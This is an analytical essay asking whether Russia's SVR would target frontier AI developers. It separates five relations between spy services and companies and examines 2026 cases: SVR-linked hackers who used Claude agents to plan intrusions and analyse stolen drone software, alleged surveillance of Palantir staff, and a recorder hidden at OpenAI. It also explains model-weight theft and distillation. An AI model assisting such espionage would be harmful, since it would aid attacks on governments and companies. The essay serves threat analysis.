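# Would Russia's foreign intelligence service target frontier AI developers?

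## The SVR, the AI developers and what counts as targeting

The Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) is Russia's civilian agency for spying abroad. It succeeded the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign espionage branch, and took its present form as the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. It is based at Yasenevo, in Moscow, and Sergei Naryshkin, its director since 2016, reports directly to the president. The SVR collects political, economic and scientific intelligence, according to *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. That remit covers almost any important foreign company, including those that build AI. Whether the SVR would target them is a separate question, and the answer depends on which Russian service one means and what one counts as targeting.

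The SVR's break with the KGB was superficial. *Russia's Security State Will Not Abandon Dark Arts* (Borogan and Soldatov, 2026) describes how Yevgeny Primakov, the SVR's director in the 1990s, made it look more like a think tank than a spy agency. The SVR also merged its North American directorate with the Latin American one, as if the United States were no longer the main adversary. When the CIA then asked it to give up "active measures", the KGB's term for covert subversion, SVR generals replied that they had disbanded the unit responsible, but they had actually renamed it Department M and left the same people in charge. The SVR's statements about its intentions are therefore weak evidence. CEPA, the think tank that published the article, adds in an overview of the Russian services that the SVR never went through structural reform and that its capabilities, including in hacking, grew significantly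 in the 2010s.

### Officers, illegals and hackers

Most SVR officers abroad have traditionally worked from embassies and consulates under diplomatic cover. This gives them immunity, so a host government that catches one will usually expel the officer rather than prosecute. Large-scale expulsions still damage Russian intelligence. According to Riehle (2024), in *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities*, 34 countries expelled more than 700 officials from Russian embassies after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two-thirds of them in the first six weeks. The losses fell mainly on the SVR and military intelligence.

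"Illegals" have no such protection. They live abroad for years under false identities, with no visible tie to the Russian state, and Riehle describes them as a strategic asset used mainly to gather political information. One of them, Sergey Cherkasov, took a degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington under another name and won an internship at the International Criminal Court before the Dutch government turned him away in 2022. Cherkasov worked for military intelligence, which also runs illegals, so an illegal is not necessarily an SVR officer. Moscow now relies more on illegals, non-Russian recruits and operations run from Russia, according to ICDS's *Adapting to War* (2026), a study from a research centre in Tallinn.

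The SVR doesn't need an embassy to hack its targets. Microsoft calls the SVR's hacking group Midnight Blizzard; other companies and governments call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2022) describes the group as putting secrecy first, collecting intelligence rather than breaking things, and trying to stay inside a network as long as it can. The US government holds the group responsible for the SolarWinds operation, in which the hackers exploited one software supplier to enter government and private networks.

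### Why "Russia did it" does not mean "the SVR did it"

Two other Russian services spy abroad. The GRU (now officially the Main Directorate, or GU) is the military intelligence service. It collects intelligence for the armed forces, commands special forces, and carries out sabotage and assassinations. The UK government's *Profile GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* lists three GRU units with known hacking capabilities and says it is unclear whether one of them coordinates with the other two. The FSB, the largest of the three services, is responsible for domestic security. It handles counterintelligence inside Russia, but it also spies on the former Soviet states, pursues Russian exiles abroad and has its own hackers.

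*How the Ukraine War Has Changed the Game for the Kremlin's Operatives* says that before the war, the SVR was generally understood to handle political and industrial espionage while the GRU kept to military matters. The article argues that the services have since shifted their orientation, and the division was never firm. The Estonian Internal Security Service's yearbook, as summarised in The Baltic Times' *ISS* (2026), says that all three Russian intelligence services gather intelligence on other countries' intentions and capabilities and try to sway foreign decision-makers.

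The best-known overlap dates from 2016, when SVR and GRU hackers both broke into US political campaigns. The Congressional Research Service cites rivalry for money, staff and influence as a possible reason why Russian units run similar operations while apparently unaware of each other. It also notes that FSB units have altered other groups' exposed malware to pass as them. Two of the 17 GRU and SVR officers expelled by the Netherlands in March 2022 had been collecting information on computer electronics, but Riehle points out that the public record does not show which service they belonged to. Coordination between the services may be improving. ICDS reports an improvement in 2026, while the Congressional Research Service still saw an arguable lack of coordination in December 2025. Closer coordination would make it even harder to infer the service from the target, because one service could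 collect on another's behalf.

It matters to an AI company which Russian agency hacked it, and a headline that names only "Russia" leaves the likely motive unclear. A GRU break-in would suggest interest in something the army could use. FSB hackers might only be looking for a Russian émigré who works there. If the SVR stole a mailbox, it would more naturally use the emails for a report on what Washington is planning.

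### What a frontier developer is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights little by little until the model's predictions improve. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute a reply to a user's request. A single reply takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, though serving millions of people still fills data centres. Because the weights are stored as files, anyone who copies them and has enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight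 models, but the three named here keep the weights of their strongest models secret. An outsider without the weights can still try distillation, which means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. The resulting model is usually worse than the original, but distillation doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems.

### Five relations between a spy service and a company

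News reports tend to put very different events under one heading, "Russian spies and AI companies". This section separates five of them, using invented examples.

- Using the product. An SVR analyst opens an account under a false name and has a chatbot summarise 300 pages of minutes stolen from a European ministry.
- Reaching the company by accident through a shared supplier. Hackers tamper with an accounting program because a foreign ministry uses it. An AI developer happens to use the same program and installs the same bad update.
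- Collecting information held there about others. Hackers read a developer's mail to learn what a defence ministry, one of its customers, has asked it to build.
- Stealing its technology. An engineer sells training code and a copy of the weights to a "consultant" who works for the SVR.
- Harassing or sabotaging it. Operatives publish an executive's private messages, or wipe the company's servers in the week of a product launch.

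A workable test for targeting is whether somebody set out to get at the company's systems, staff or data. Stealing its technology meets this test, but using its product does not, because the analyst in the example wants the contents of the minutes and the chatbot is only a tool. Although the developer has good reason to object and close the account, nobody has spied on it. Distillation is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary use from the outside, but its purpose is to copy what the company has made, so it belongs with theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise covers illicit distillation in a separate chapter from hackers who used the company's models as tools.

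Gaining access to an AI developer by accident also fails the test for targeting, at least at the moment of entry. An operation through a supplier may give the hackers access to more organisations than they have time to exploit, so they have to choose among them. The operation becomes targeting if they notice the AI developer on the list of victims and go back for its email, but not if they never return, however alarming the clean-up.

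Collecting on others counts as targeting the developer, though this is the relation most open to dispute. The service still selects the company and spends effort on getting into it, and the company's own defences have to stop it. One could object that the defence ministry is the real target and the developer only holds its papers. That fairly describes the motive, and it means the service would lose interest if the ministry took its business elsewhere. But excluding such cases would bias the inquiry, because it would rule out by definition the possibility that a service devoted to political secrets might enter an AI company without caring much about AI.

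Harassment and sabotage also count as targeting, though they are not espionage. They are less relevant to the SVR than to rival Russian services. The Congressional Research Service links most of the recent sabotage in Europe to the GRU and, to a lesser degree, the FSB.

### Capability, intent and priority

Capability is whether a service could do something, intent is whether it wants to, and priority is how much else it would give up to do it. People arguing about Russian spying often infer priority from capability. The SVR could surely read a small food company's mail, but nobody supposes that it wants to. It may well want a frontier developer's model weights without making them a priority. In that case, its officers would gladly accept the weights from a volunteer who approached them, but would have assigned nobody to look for them.

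Capability, intent and priority each require different evidence. Past intrusions into well-defended networks show capability. Intent shows in whom the operators select and what they search for once inside. The best evidence of intent would be a collection requirement, a request from a state customer that tells the service what to obtain, but those are secret. Priority shows in persistence and the resources committed, such as repeated attempts after failure or the use of an asset that took years to build. For example, the GRU's use of Cherkasov, an illegal with an American degree, against one court is good evidence that Moscow cared a great deal about that court.

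Riehle finds that since 2022 the war in Ukraine has drawn most Russian intelligence collection towards targets connected with it, many of them low-level, such as rail shipments of arms through Poland. The SVR has also moved resources towards Africa and other parts of the "global south", according to ICDS. Spying on an AI developer in San Francisco would have to compete with these priorities for officers and attention.

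However, this argument is weaker if hacking takes less skilled labour, because a service can then go further down its list of targets and may still hack a company of medium priority. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described hackers, apparently from Midnight Blizzard, who had handed a significant share of their work to AI agents. The reduction in labour is much smaller for human spies, since an illegal still takes years to prepare.

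### Reading the public evidence

Nearly everything outsiders know about the SVR comes from operations that somebody caught and then chose to publicise. Riehle, who works from reports of arrests and investigations, calls this evidence incomplete and imperfect, since many cases never become public and others surface only after a delay. Because of this delay, newly exposed cases can reflect old priorities. All seven illegals whom Riehle records as exposed after February 2022 had begun their assignments before the invasion of Ukraine, so their targets reflect what Moscow wanted then.

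The sample also overrepresents conspicuous operations. GRU operations are often brazen and draw publicity, whereas the SVR's hackers try not to be noticed. An absence of known break-ins at AI companies is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of interest for the SVR than for the GRU. It is still some evidence, because large and repeated campaigns are hard to hide for long.

Company reports are also biased toward unusual cases. Anthropic presents the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Such reports can show that something happened, but not how often.

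Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners assessed that APT29 is "almost certainly part of the SVR", a judgement that appears in CISA's *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*, a US government list of advisories. They expressed very little doubt by choosing "almost certainly". US intelligence agencies' analytic standards define that term as a probability of 95 to 99 percent, compared with 55 to 80 percent for "likely", and the British scale is similar.

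"Consistent with" is a much weaker claim. It means the evidence is roughly what one would expect if the hypothesis were true, though a rival hypothesis might fit equally well. Suppose SVR and FSB hackers would each leave traces of Russian in their code nine times out of ten. Finding such traces is consistent with the SVR being responsible, but doesn't favour the SVR over the FSB. An analyst who writes "likely" has weighed the alternatives and judged that the hypothesis is probably true.

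The September 2026 case shows how the two kinds of statement combine. According to The Insider, Anthropic said its identification of the hackers was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Martin writes that the activity "aligned with" that group, which Western agencies have attributed to the SVR. Linking the activity to the SVR therefore takes two steps, from the activity to the group and from the group to the service, and the second is much firmer than the first. A claim about motive adds a third. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 80 percent sure that Midnight Blizzard carried out a break-in, 95 percent sure that Midnight Blizzard is the SVR, and 60 percent sure, given both, that the hackers came for the company's technology. Each step is at least "likely", but the probability that all three are true is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 46 percent.

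## Russian operations known to have touched AI companies

Three cases of known or suspected espionage involving AI companies became public in the autumn of 2026. Hackers linked to the SVR used Anthropic's model Claude to help steal from other organisations. US prosecutors charged a Russian man with following and photographing the staff of a Californian defence-software company, apparently Palantir. OpenAI found a recorder hidden in a conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers, a Saudi, over it. The OpenAI case has no known Russian connection, but it is the only one of the three in which prosecutors accuse someone of eavesdropping inside a frontier developer.

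### The hackers who used Claude

Anthropic describes GTG-20006, one of the numbered groups it has caught misusing its models, under the heading of Russian espionage. The company disrupted the group's activity sometime between December 2025 and August 2026. It writes that its "attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard." One operator was a Russian speaker using the handle JackPoterz, whose methods and targets Anthropic calls "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Both statements express less confidence than "likely" would, and neither mentions the SVR.

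Microsoft, which had its own view of the hackers, provides some support for this attribution. According to Martin, Anthropic cited a Microsoft investigation that linked part of the same activity to Storm-2945, a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. But Anthropic's phrase about "public reporting" leaves open how far it relied on Microsoft, so the two companies' judgements should not be counted as independent.

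Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or included in its planning. They were government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. The hackers most often targeted members of Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service, and sought the private WhatsApp conversations of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. Their targets also included people connected with US foreign policy.

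A few targets had no obvious link to the war. The hackers broke into a North African government's technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic treats this as an exception to the pattern and doesn't explain why the hackers wanted the data.

The drone industry was the second recurring target, and here the group did steal technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, targeted a manufacturer of military drones, and stole the complete software development kit (the code and documentation that let programmers build on a product) for a vision system that interprets images from a drone's camera. The hackers then spent several days analyzing the system with Claude's help. They worked out its architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of a product the company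 had not yet announced. Anthropic adds that firmware (the software built into a device) for drone control and AI vision "appeared to be of particular interest".

This is AI technology, but it is very different from a frontier model. Drone software has to run on a small chip and recognise a few kinds of object quickly, whereas a frontier model needs a data centre and answers questions on almost anything. Russia could use the stolen kit to improve its own drones, or to learn what confuses the system and protect its vehicles that way. The list of suppliers would help with either aim, and would also show which deliveries to disrupt. Anthropic doesn't say which of these the hackers intended. All of these uses would serve the war in Ukraine, and the hackers could have pursued any of them without being interested in chatbots or the companies that make them.

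Anthropic's list of target types does not include AI developers. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so a "defence-industrial company" on the list could also train its own models, but nothing in the account suggests that any target was a frontier developer. The omission is some evidence that AI developers weren't targeted, because the list covers planning and reconnaissance as well as successful break-ins. A list of successes alone might omit AI developers because they were too well defended.

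Of the five relations between a spy service and a company, the hackers' relation to Anthropic was use of its product. They rented Claude, much as other customers do, and Anthropic describes no attempt by the group to enter the company's systems, recruit its staff or copy Claude through distillation. The hackers, who are linked to the SVR, did steal AI technology from the drone companies, but it would be wrong to write that they stole Anthropic's.

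The operation could still have collected data from an AI developer's staff by accident. The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and it might have collected data from any guest who logged on, including an OpenAI engineer at a conference in Europe. But Anthropic reports that the hackers used the guest data to narrow their search and were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. A visiting AI engineer would have been useful to them only if they had also wanted something from an AI company.

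Other Russia-linked customers appear in the same Anthropic document. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) mentions separate Claude users who ran pro-Kremlin disinformation in Africa and Moldova. The number of Russia-linked users weakens one motive for theft, because an intelligence service that can rent a capable model has less need to steal one.

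### The Russian charged with watching Palantir's staff

On 18 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian whom FBI agents had arrested in California on 30 October. The four counts include conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, and interstate stalking. A grand jury found enough evidence to charge him, but the allegations below have not been proven in court.

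According to FBI agent Wong's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), D'iu entered the United States illegally in June or July 2026 and received instructions and money to research and stalk employees of "a large technology and defense company" in order to gather information for Russia. The complaint doesn't name the company. Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that the indictment describes a publicly traded business whose software Ukraine uses in the war, and that D'iu took photographs at cafés a short walk from Palantir's offices in Palo Alto. Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) notes that Reuters and BBC News Russian also identified the company as Palantir. Palantir didn't respond to Martin's request for comment.

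Investigators say that D'iu's handlers, whom he knew through Telegram, sent him to photograph employees' laptop screens and to carry equipment meant to pick up data from employees nearby. They also gave him profiles of employees, including one executive, with home addresses, relatives, career histories and notes on each person's "strengths and weaknesses". He checked addresses by knocking on doors and pretending to deliver food. In early September he allegedly followed a woman for nearly 30 miles from the Palo Alto office towards San Francisco, until she called the police. He later told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. According to Martin, he received three payments of $15,000 in cash. The filings don't record whether he obtained any employee's data.

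Investigators say the motive was Palantir's help to Ukraine. D'iu told them that his handlers had given this reason and said he was working for "the Motherland". Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* quotes US Attorney Craig Missakian describing a "state-sponsored operation to target and harass employees" because of that help. Some of this evidence comes from what the handlers told D'iu, whom they had recruited online and had reason to flatter. But the choice of Palantir supports their account, because the company's work for Ukraine is well known.

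Officials are firm that the Russian state was responsible, but much less specific about which part of it. Martin quotes an assistant director of the FBI as saying that the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. WDBO's *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it was not immediately clear who had given D'iu his tasks. Press accounts of the indictment and of the Justice Department's announcement mention the Russian government or its intelligence services in general, and none of them names the SVR, the GRU or the FSB as responsible. Wong singles out the FSB in a background overview of how Russian services use criminals, but doesn't assign D'iu to it.

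The way the operation was run gives little reason to suspect the SVR. D'iu used accounts in his own name to search for the company and employees' addresses, and he ran a red light while following someone. His mother told BBC News Russian that he had said he was working as a security guard. He looks like what the FBI calls a "disposable agent", someone a service can lose without losing an officer or a secret. That fits the GRU's reputation for brazen work better than the SVR's preference for staying unnoticed. But this is weak evidence, since any of the services could hire such a person through intermediaries to avoid being traced.

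If the allegations are true, this was targeting by any definition, and it combines two of the five relations. Photographing screens and collecting data looks like an attempt to learn what Palantir was doing for Ukraine, which is close to collecting information about others. Following employees home looks more like harassment, although a service might also do this to find addresses and personal weaknesses it could use to recruit or blackmail someone. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that the handlers wanted Palantir's AI.

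Palantir sells data analysis software to customers including the Pentagon and Ukraine, but it isn't a frontier developer. The case matters for frontier developers mainly because the handlers seem to have noticed Palantir through its having a customer at war with Russia, and a frontier developer could acquire such a customer too. The case would also show that Russian handlers are willing to send someone to Silicon Valley in person, though they risk far less by sending a disposable recruit than by sending an officer or an illegal.

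### The recorder at OpenAI

The Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper, with its contents encrypted. FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged with interception of oral communications, a much narrower accusation than espionage or theft of trade secrets.

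Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, business deals and the company's dealings with government. The company also briefed government officials there, according to a prosecutors' memo reported in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). A single recorder could therefore have captured both technical and political secrets. Its location doesn't show which the person who planted it was after, and the complaint gives no details of what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

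Prosecutors did find contacts with the Saudi state. According to the memo, Alfozan frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and repeatedly tried to recruit him for it. Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and after his arrest a Saudi military official allegedly paid for his family's flight out of the United States. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which the judge found "problematic", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

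These contacts would be consistent with a government having an agent in the company, or with a government wanting to hire a well-placed engineer and bring him home. The recorder is harder to explain by a change of job, but it doesn't show who would have listened to it. The prosecution had not resolved these questions by late November. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which reports the remark, notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying.

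The investigation isn't over. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion seemed to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. For now the case fits none of the five relations, because each requires a spy service and nobody has shown that one was involved. None of these accounts mentions Russia.

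Officials' language suggested a foreign link that the charge did not include. When the arrest became public, the Director of National Intelligence spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director called such protection one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Six weeks later, a judge did not see espionage in the evidence. Officials also spoke early and firmly in the D'iu case, but the charges there include acting for a foreign government, so prosecutors have committed to proving that in court.

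### What the missing case is worth

None of these accounts describes a confirmed SVR intrusion into a frontier developer. The hackers with the strongest link to the SVR were Anthropic's customers. The man accused of spying on a Silicon Valley company has no public link to the SVR, and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI has no public link to Russia. If no other case has come to light, either the SVR has not tried or nobody has detected or disclosed its attempts.

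The targets of GTG-20006 are the best evidence that the SVR has not tried to target frontier AI developers, or at least not hard. Anthropic could see whom the group was scouting as well as whom it stole from, and the hackers spent their time on Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and drone makers. They evidently had the skill and labour to go after other companies. The D'iu case also supports this, whichever service was behind it, because the war determined the choice of target there too.

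But Anthropic is poorly placed to see whether the group targets AI developers. Hackers who meant to break into Anthropic would be foolish to plan it in conversations that Anthropic can read, and they might be nearly as wary of planning an attack on OpenAI there. And if Microsoft is right that the activity belongs to one sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, other parts of the group may have other assignments, so one team's list of Ukrainian targets wouldn't show what the rest of the group is targeting.

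The way these three cases came to light is one reason to think there may have been other attempts that were never detected or disclosed. A frightened driver called the police about D'iu, OpenAI's staff found a physical object behind a television, and Anthropic noticed misuse of its own product. An SVR hacker who copied an AI executive's mailbox from Moscow would not be discovered in any of these ways. The D'iu and OpenAI cases also became public because there was somebody in California to arrest, which forced prosecutors to file documents in court. Hackers in Russia usually can't be arrested, so publicity depends far more on what the victim or a government chooses to say.

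Companies have mixed reasons to disclose what they find. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows of the misuse in Anthropic's report only because the company investigated and stopped it. According to Martin, he warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless encouraged or required to. He was talking about misuse of a product, where the company can at least say it caught a criminal. Developers should be more tempted to keep quiet about a break-in at their own offices, because disclosing it means admitting that their defences failed.

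Public accounts of a case may not name the victim. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations that GTG-20006 targeted, and neither the complaint against D'iu nor the one against Alfozan named the company. Journalists identified Palantir by matching the photographs and the description, and OpenAI confirmed its own case. Some published report could already include an AI developer described only as "a US technology company".

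The absence of a public case is stronger evidence against an attempt if an attempt would probably have become public. Assuming, only for illustration, a 50 percent chance that the SVR has tried to enter a frontier developer, the absence of a case lowers that probability to about 44 percent if an attempt had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. If the chance of exposure was 70 percent, the probability falls to about 23 percent.

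The lower figure for exposure seems more reasonable for a single quiet theft of email, and the higher one for a years-long campaign against several developers, with repeated attempts after each failure. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that the SVR has never tried. It is better evidence that the SVR does not rank frontier developers alongside Ukrainian ministries, because if it did, it would probably have left more traces by now.

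## Political intelligence as the SVR's first task

The SVR would rank Ukrainian ministries and European embassies above AI developers if its main job were to find out what other governments intend to do. Riehle (2022) supports that description of the job in *Russian Intelligence*, a textbook from the US National Intelligence University, writing that political intelligence was a major effort for the KGB, remains one for the SVR, and is meant to help Russia's leaders make foreign policy. That means learning what other governments are agreeing in private and how they will react to Russia's next move. An official of MI5, Britain's security service, said in 2011 that Russia wants information it can use to "formulate policies which win maximum advantage".

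But under Russian law the SVR is also supposed to help Russian industry, and Russia's president expects it to. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about some kinds of spying than others.

### What the law and the president ask for

The SVR works under the Law on Foreign Intelligence. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed it in December 1995 and President Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1996, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *…and New Law*. Article 5 lists three aims for intelligence. The first is to give the president, parliament and government the information they need for political, economic, defence, scientific, technical and ecological decisions. The second is to create conditions in which Russia's security policy can succeed. The third is to assist the country's economic development, scientific and technical progress, and military-technical security.

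Security Art Work's *The Russian ICC (XV)* (2018), part of a series on Russian intelligence, reduces Russia's intelligence needs to defending the country and protecting its economy. The second includes stealing scientific or technical information to give Russia a competitive advantage. The 1996 law's 1992 predecessor already required the SVR to "support the economic development and scientific and technical progress of the country", as quoted by Romania's intelligence academy, ANIMV (2024).

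So the SVR may legally collect almost anything. The statute lists politics first among the subjects, but the order isn't a ranking, and the third aim makes technology a purpose in its own right.

Putin was more specific on 30 June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he spoke at SVR headquarters to mark a hundred years of illegal intelligence. According to the official transcript, *Vladimir Putin congratulated current staff and veterans of the Foreign Intelligence Service* (President of Russia, 2022), he began by saying that the SVR and the other services "prioritise strategic forecasting of international processes" and that their analysis must be realistic and free of wishful thinking. He gave the West as an example of wishful thinking. Russia's own FSB had recently made the same mistake when it forecast that victory in Ukraine would take only a few days, as Riehle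 recounts in his 2024 article on the war. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers think that Russian agencies habitually shape their intelligence to support what the leadership already believes.

After a long passage on the decline of Western dominance, Putin turned to the military and geostrategic plans of states and alliances that threaten or could threaten Russia, introducing this task with the words "first of all". Next he asked for "constant attention" to the world economy and finance, including the effects of foreign decisions on Russian business. He then said that helping Russia's industrial and technological development and strengthening its defence potential was, "as before, one of the priorities", and especially important under sanctions. He called the fight against terrorism "another key objective", mentioning support for Russian units in Syria and the routes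 by which terrorists receive weapons and money. He finished with the safety of Russian citizens abroad.

"First of all" is good evidence that political and military plans rank highest, because the phrase is explicit and Putin is the SVR's most important customer. The order of the other topics is much weaker evidence of their rank. Putin mentioned technology after the world economy, but he used stronger wording for technology ("one of the priorities") than for the economy ("constant attention"). The occasion also favoured politics. Putin was honouring the illegals, who mainly gather political information, and he spent much of the speech arguing against the West, clearly for a wider audience. And no president would disclose the SVR's real collection requirements in a speech at a monument.

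The remark on technology is harder to dismiss as rhetoric. Putin gained little by announcing that his spies help Russian industry, and foreign companies could take it as a warning. The Record's *Fears grow of Russian spies turning to industrial espionage* reports that some experts did, and advised Western companies to be on "full alert". Putin also credited undercover agents with "invaluable assistance" to Soviet industry and science during the Cold War, so he evidently sees such help as a traditional part of their work.

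### What the SVR has gone after

Some real collection requirements have become public, but they are old. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, brought out documents that set the KGB's foreign priorities for the previous few years. The priorities for 1984 included signs of a surprise nuclear attack, Western strategy towards the Soviet Union and the political situation inside the United States. Riehle compares these with the apparent aims of recent Russian operations and finds notable continuity. The main changes are that Moscow has lost the Warsaw Pact and now worries about its influence over the former Soviet states, and that it wants to keep China close instead of treating it as a threat.

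What Putin named "first of all" would have fitted easily into the 1984 list. But the comparison can't show that politics outranked technology, because Riehle made it for a chapter on political intelligence and covers technology in another.

Staffing is better evidence of the priority the SVR gives to political intelligence. The SVR divides its stations abroad, called *rezidenturas*, into sections for different kinds of intelligence, and Riehle reports that the political section is the largest. Sergey Tretyakov, deputy head of the SVR's station at the United Nations in the 1990s, later said Russia had recruited diplomats from Germany, Greece, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and elsewhere. They supplied information on US policy, NATO discussions and Central European countries' hopes of joining NATO and the European Union, and some may not have known they were talking to spies. However, a station at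 the United Nations would collect from diplomats regardless of Moscow's wider priorities, so Tretyakov's account is a poor guide to what SVR officers did in other places, such as San Francisco.

The FBI's case against the illegals it arrested in the United States in 2010 includes a message, decrypted by the bureau, that comes close to a modern collection requirement. In it, Moscow described the agents' main mission as "to search and develop ties in policymaking circles" and to send back reports. Their education, houses and bank accounts were meant to serve that mission.

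Riehle gives the example of Lidiya Guriyeva, who lived under the name Cynthia Murphy. In 2009 she reported that she had met an associate of Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State. Moscow called this person a "very interesting target" and told Guriyeva to develop the relationship "little by little" beyond work. It hoped to get remarks on US foreign policy and rumours about the White House's internal "kitchen", a Russian expression for office politics.

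After the arrests, a spokesman said there was "no reason" to think Clinton had been a target. Riehle is not persuaded, because Russian intelligence routinely targets foreign ministers, usually through the people around them.

This is strong evidence of what the SVR wanted, because the SVR wrote the words itself and didn't expect anyone else to read them. It also shows how patient the SVR was. Guriyeva and her husband had arrived in the mid-1990s, and nearly 15 years later Moscow was still pleased with a possible source of gossip. But the illegals were only one part of the SVR, and officers with scientific training may have received quite different instructions.

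In the next case, which concerned economic intelligence, the FBI arrested Evgeny Buryakov in January 2015. He was an SVR officer working undercover at the New York office of Vnesheconombank, a Russian state bank. According to the FBI's complaint, Moscow had asked Buryakov and two SVR colleagues to gather information on possible US sanctions against Russia and US efforts to develop alternative energy. In 2013 one of the colleagues also asked Buryakov for questions that a Russian news organisation could put to the New York Stock Exchange. Buryakov suggested asking about exchange-traded funds, including how they might be used to destabilise markets, and about limits on automated trading. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Russia.

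The sanctions question belongs to political intelligence because it concerns what a government will do. Riehle similarly describes economic intelligence as the information Russia needs to understand the economic levers other countries use against it. The questions for the stock exchange don't fit as well, because they were about how a market works and how it might fail. The SVR took them to a private institution because people there knew the answers. A service that does this could also put technical questions to an AI company without planning to copy its products.

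The hackers' best-known targets of the following years were political. Riehle dates Russian break-ins at the State Department and the White House to 2013 and 2014, and security researchers have linked them to Cozy Bear. The same group entered the network of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation, in 2015, and GRU hackers followed in 2016. Riehle names the GRU and "probably the FSB" as the two intruders, but Western governments have since identified Cozy Bear as part of the SVR. The GRU arranged for the emails it stole to be published during the presidential campaign, whereas no known leak came from Cozy Bear. That would make sense if the SVR wanted to know what a future US administration might do, since publishing stolen emails alerts the victim, who can then shut the hackers out.

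Diplomats have remained a frequent target. In January 2025 the group began sending European diplomats invitations to wine tastings in the name of a European foreign ministry, according to the security company Check Point. The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2026 targeted embassies, ministries and people connected with US foreign policy, as well as drone makers. The SolarWinds operation gave the SVR access to many companies, but Riehle says its aim in US government bodies was to learn about policy towards Russia.

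Riehle also uses a broader count from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which had compiled more than 350 state-sponsored hacking incidents since 2005 and attributed 84 of them to Russia. Most of the 84 targeted defence, diplomatic, election and other government systems, or think tanks that advise governments. Eight targeted sports bodies and anti-doping organisations, six targeted journalists and media, and ten targeted infrastructure such as power grids. The count is useful for understanding Russian hacking as a whole, but it includes operations by the GRU and the FSB as well as the SVR. Riehle also counts defence ministries as political targets, although a spy there might be looking for weapon designs.

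### What the known cases leave out

Riehle argues that a country directs its intelligence services at what concerns it most, so its priorities can be inferred from their targets. This would be sound if the known operations were a fair sample, but the chance that an operation becomes known depends heavily on the kind of target.

Riehle suggests two reasons why so many known Russian hacking cases involve foreign ministries: the ministries may be soft targets, or they may have competent security staff who catch intruders. Neither explanation requires the SVR to value a foreign ministry more than a laboratory. Governments also have reasons that companies lack to publicise a breach, such as justifying sanctions or expelling diplomats.

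The theft of technology through a paid source may never be discovered. An engineer who sells documents he is allowed to read at work raises little suspicion, and his employer may never learn why a Russian product resembles its own. The network of sources in the Dutch high-tech sector became public in 2020 because the Dutch security service had found it and the government chose to expose it.

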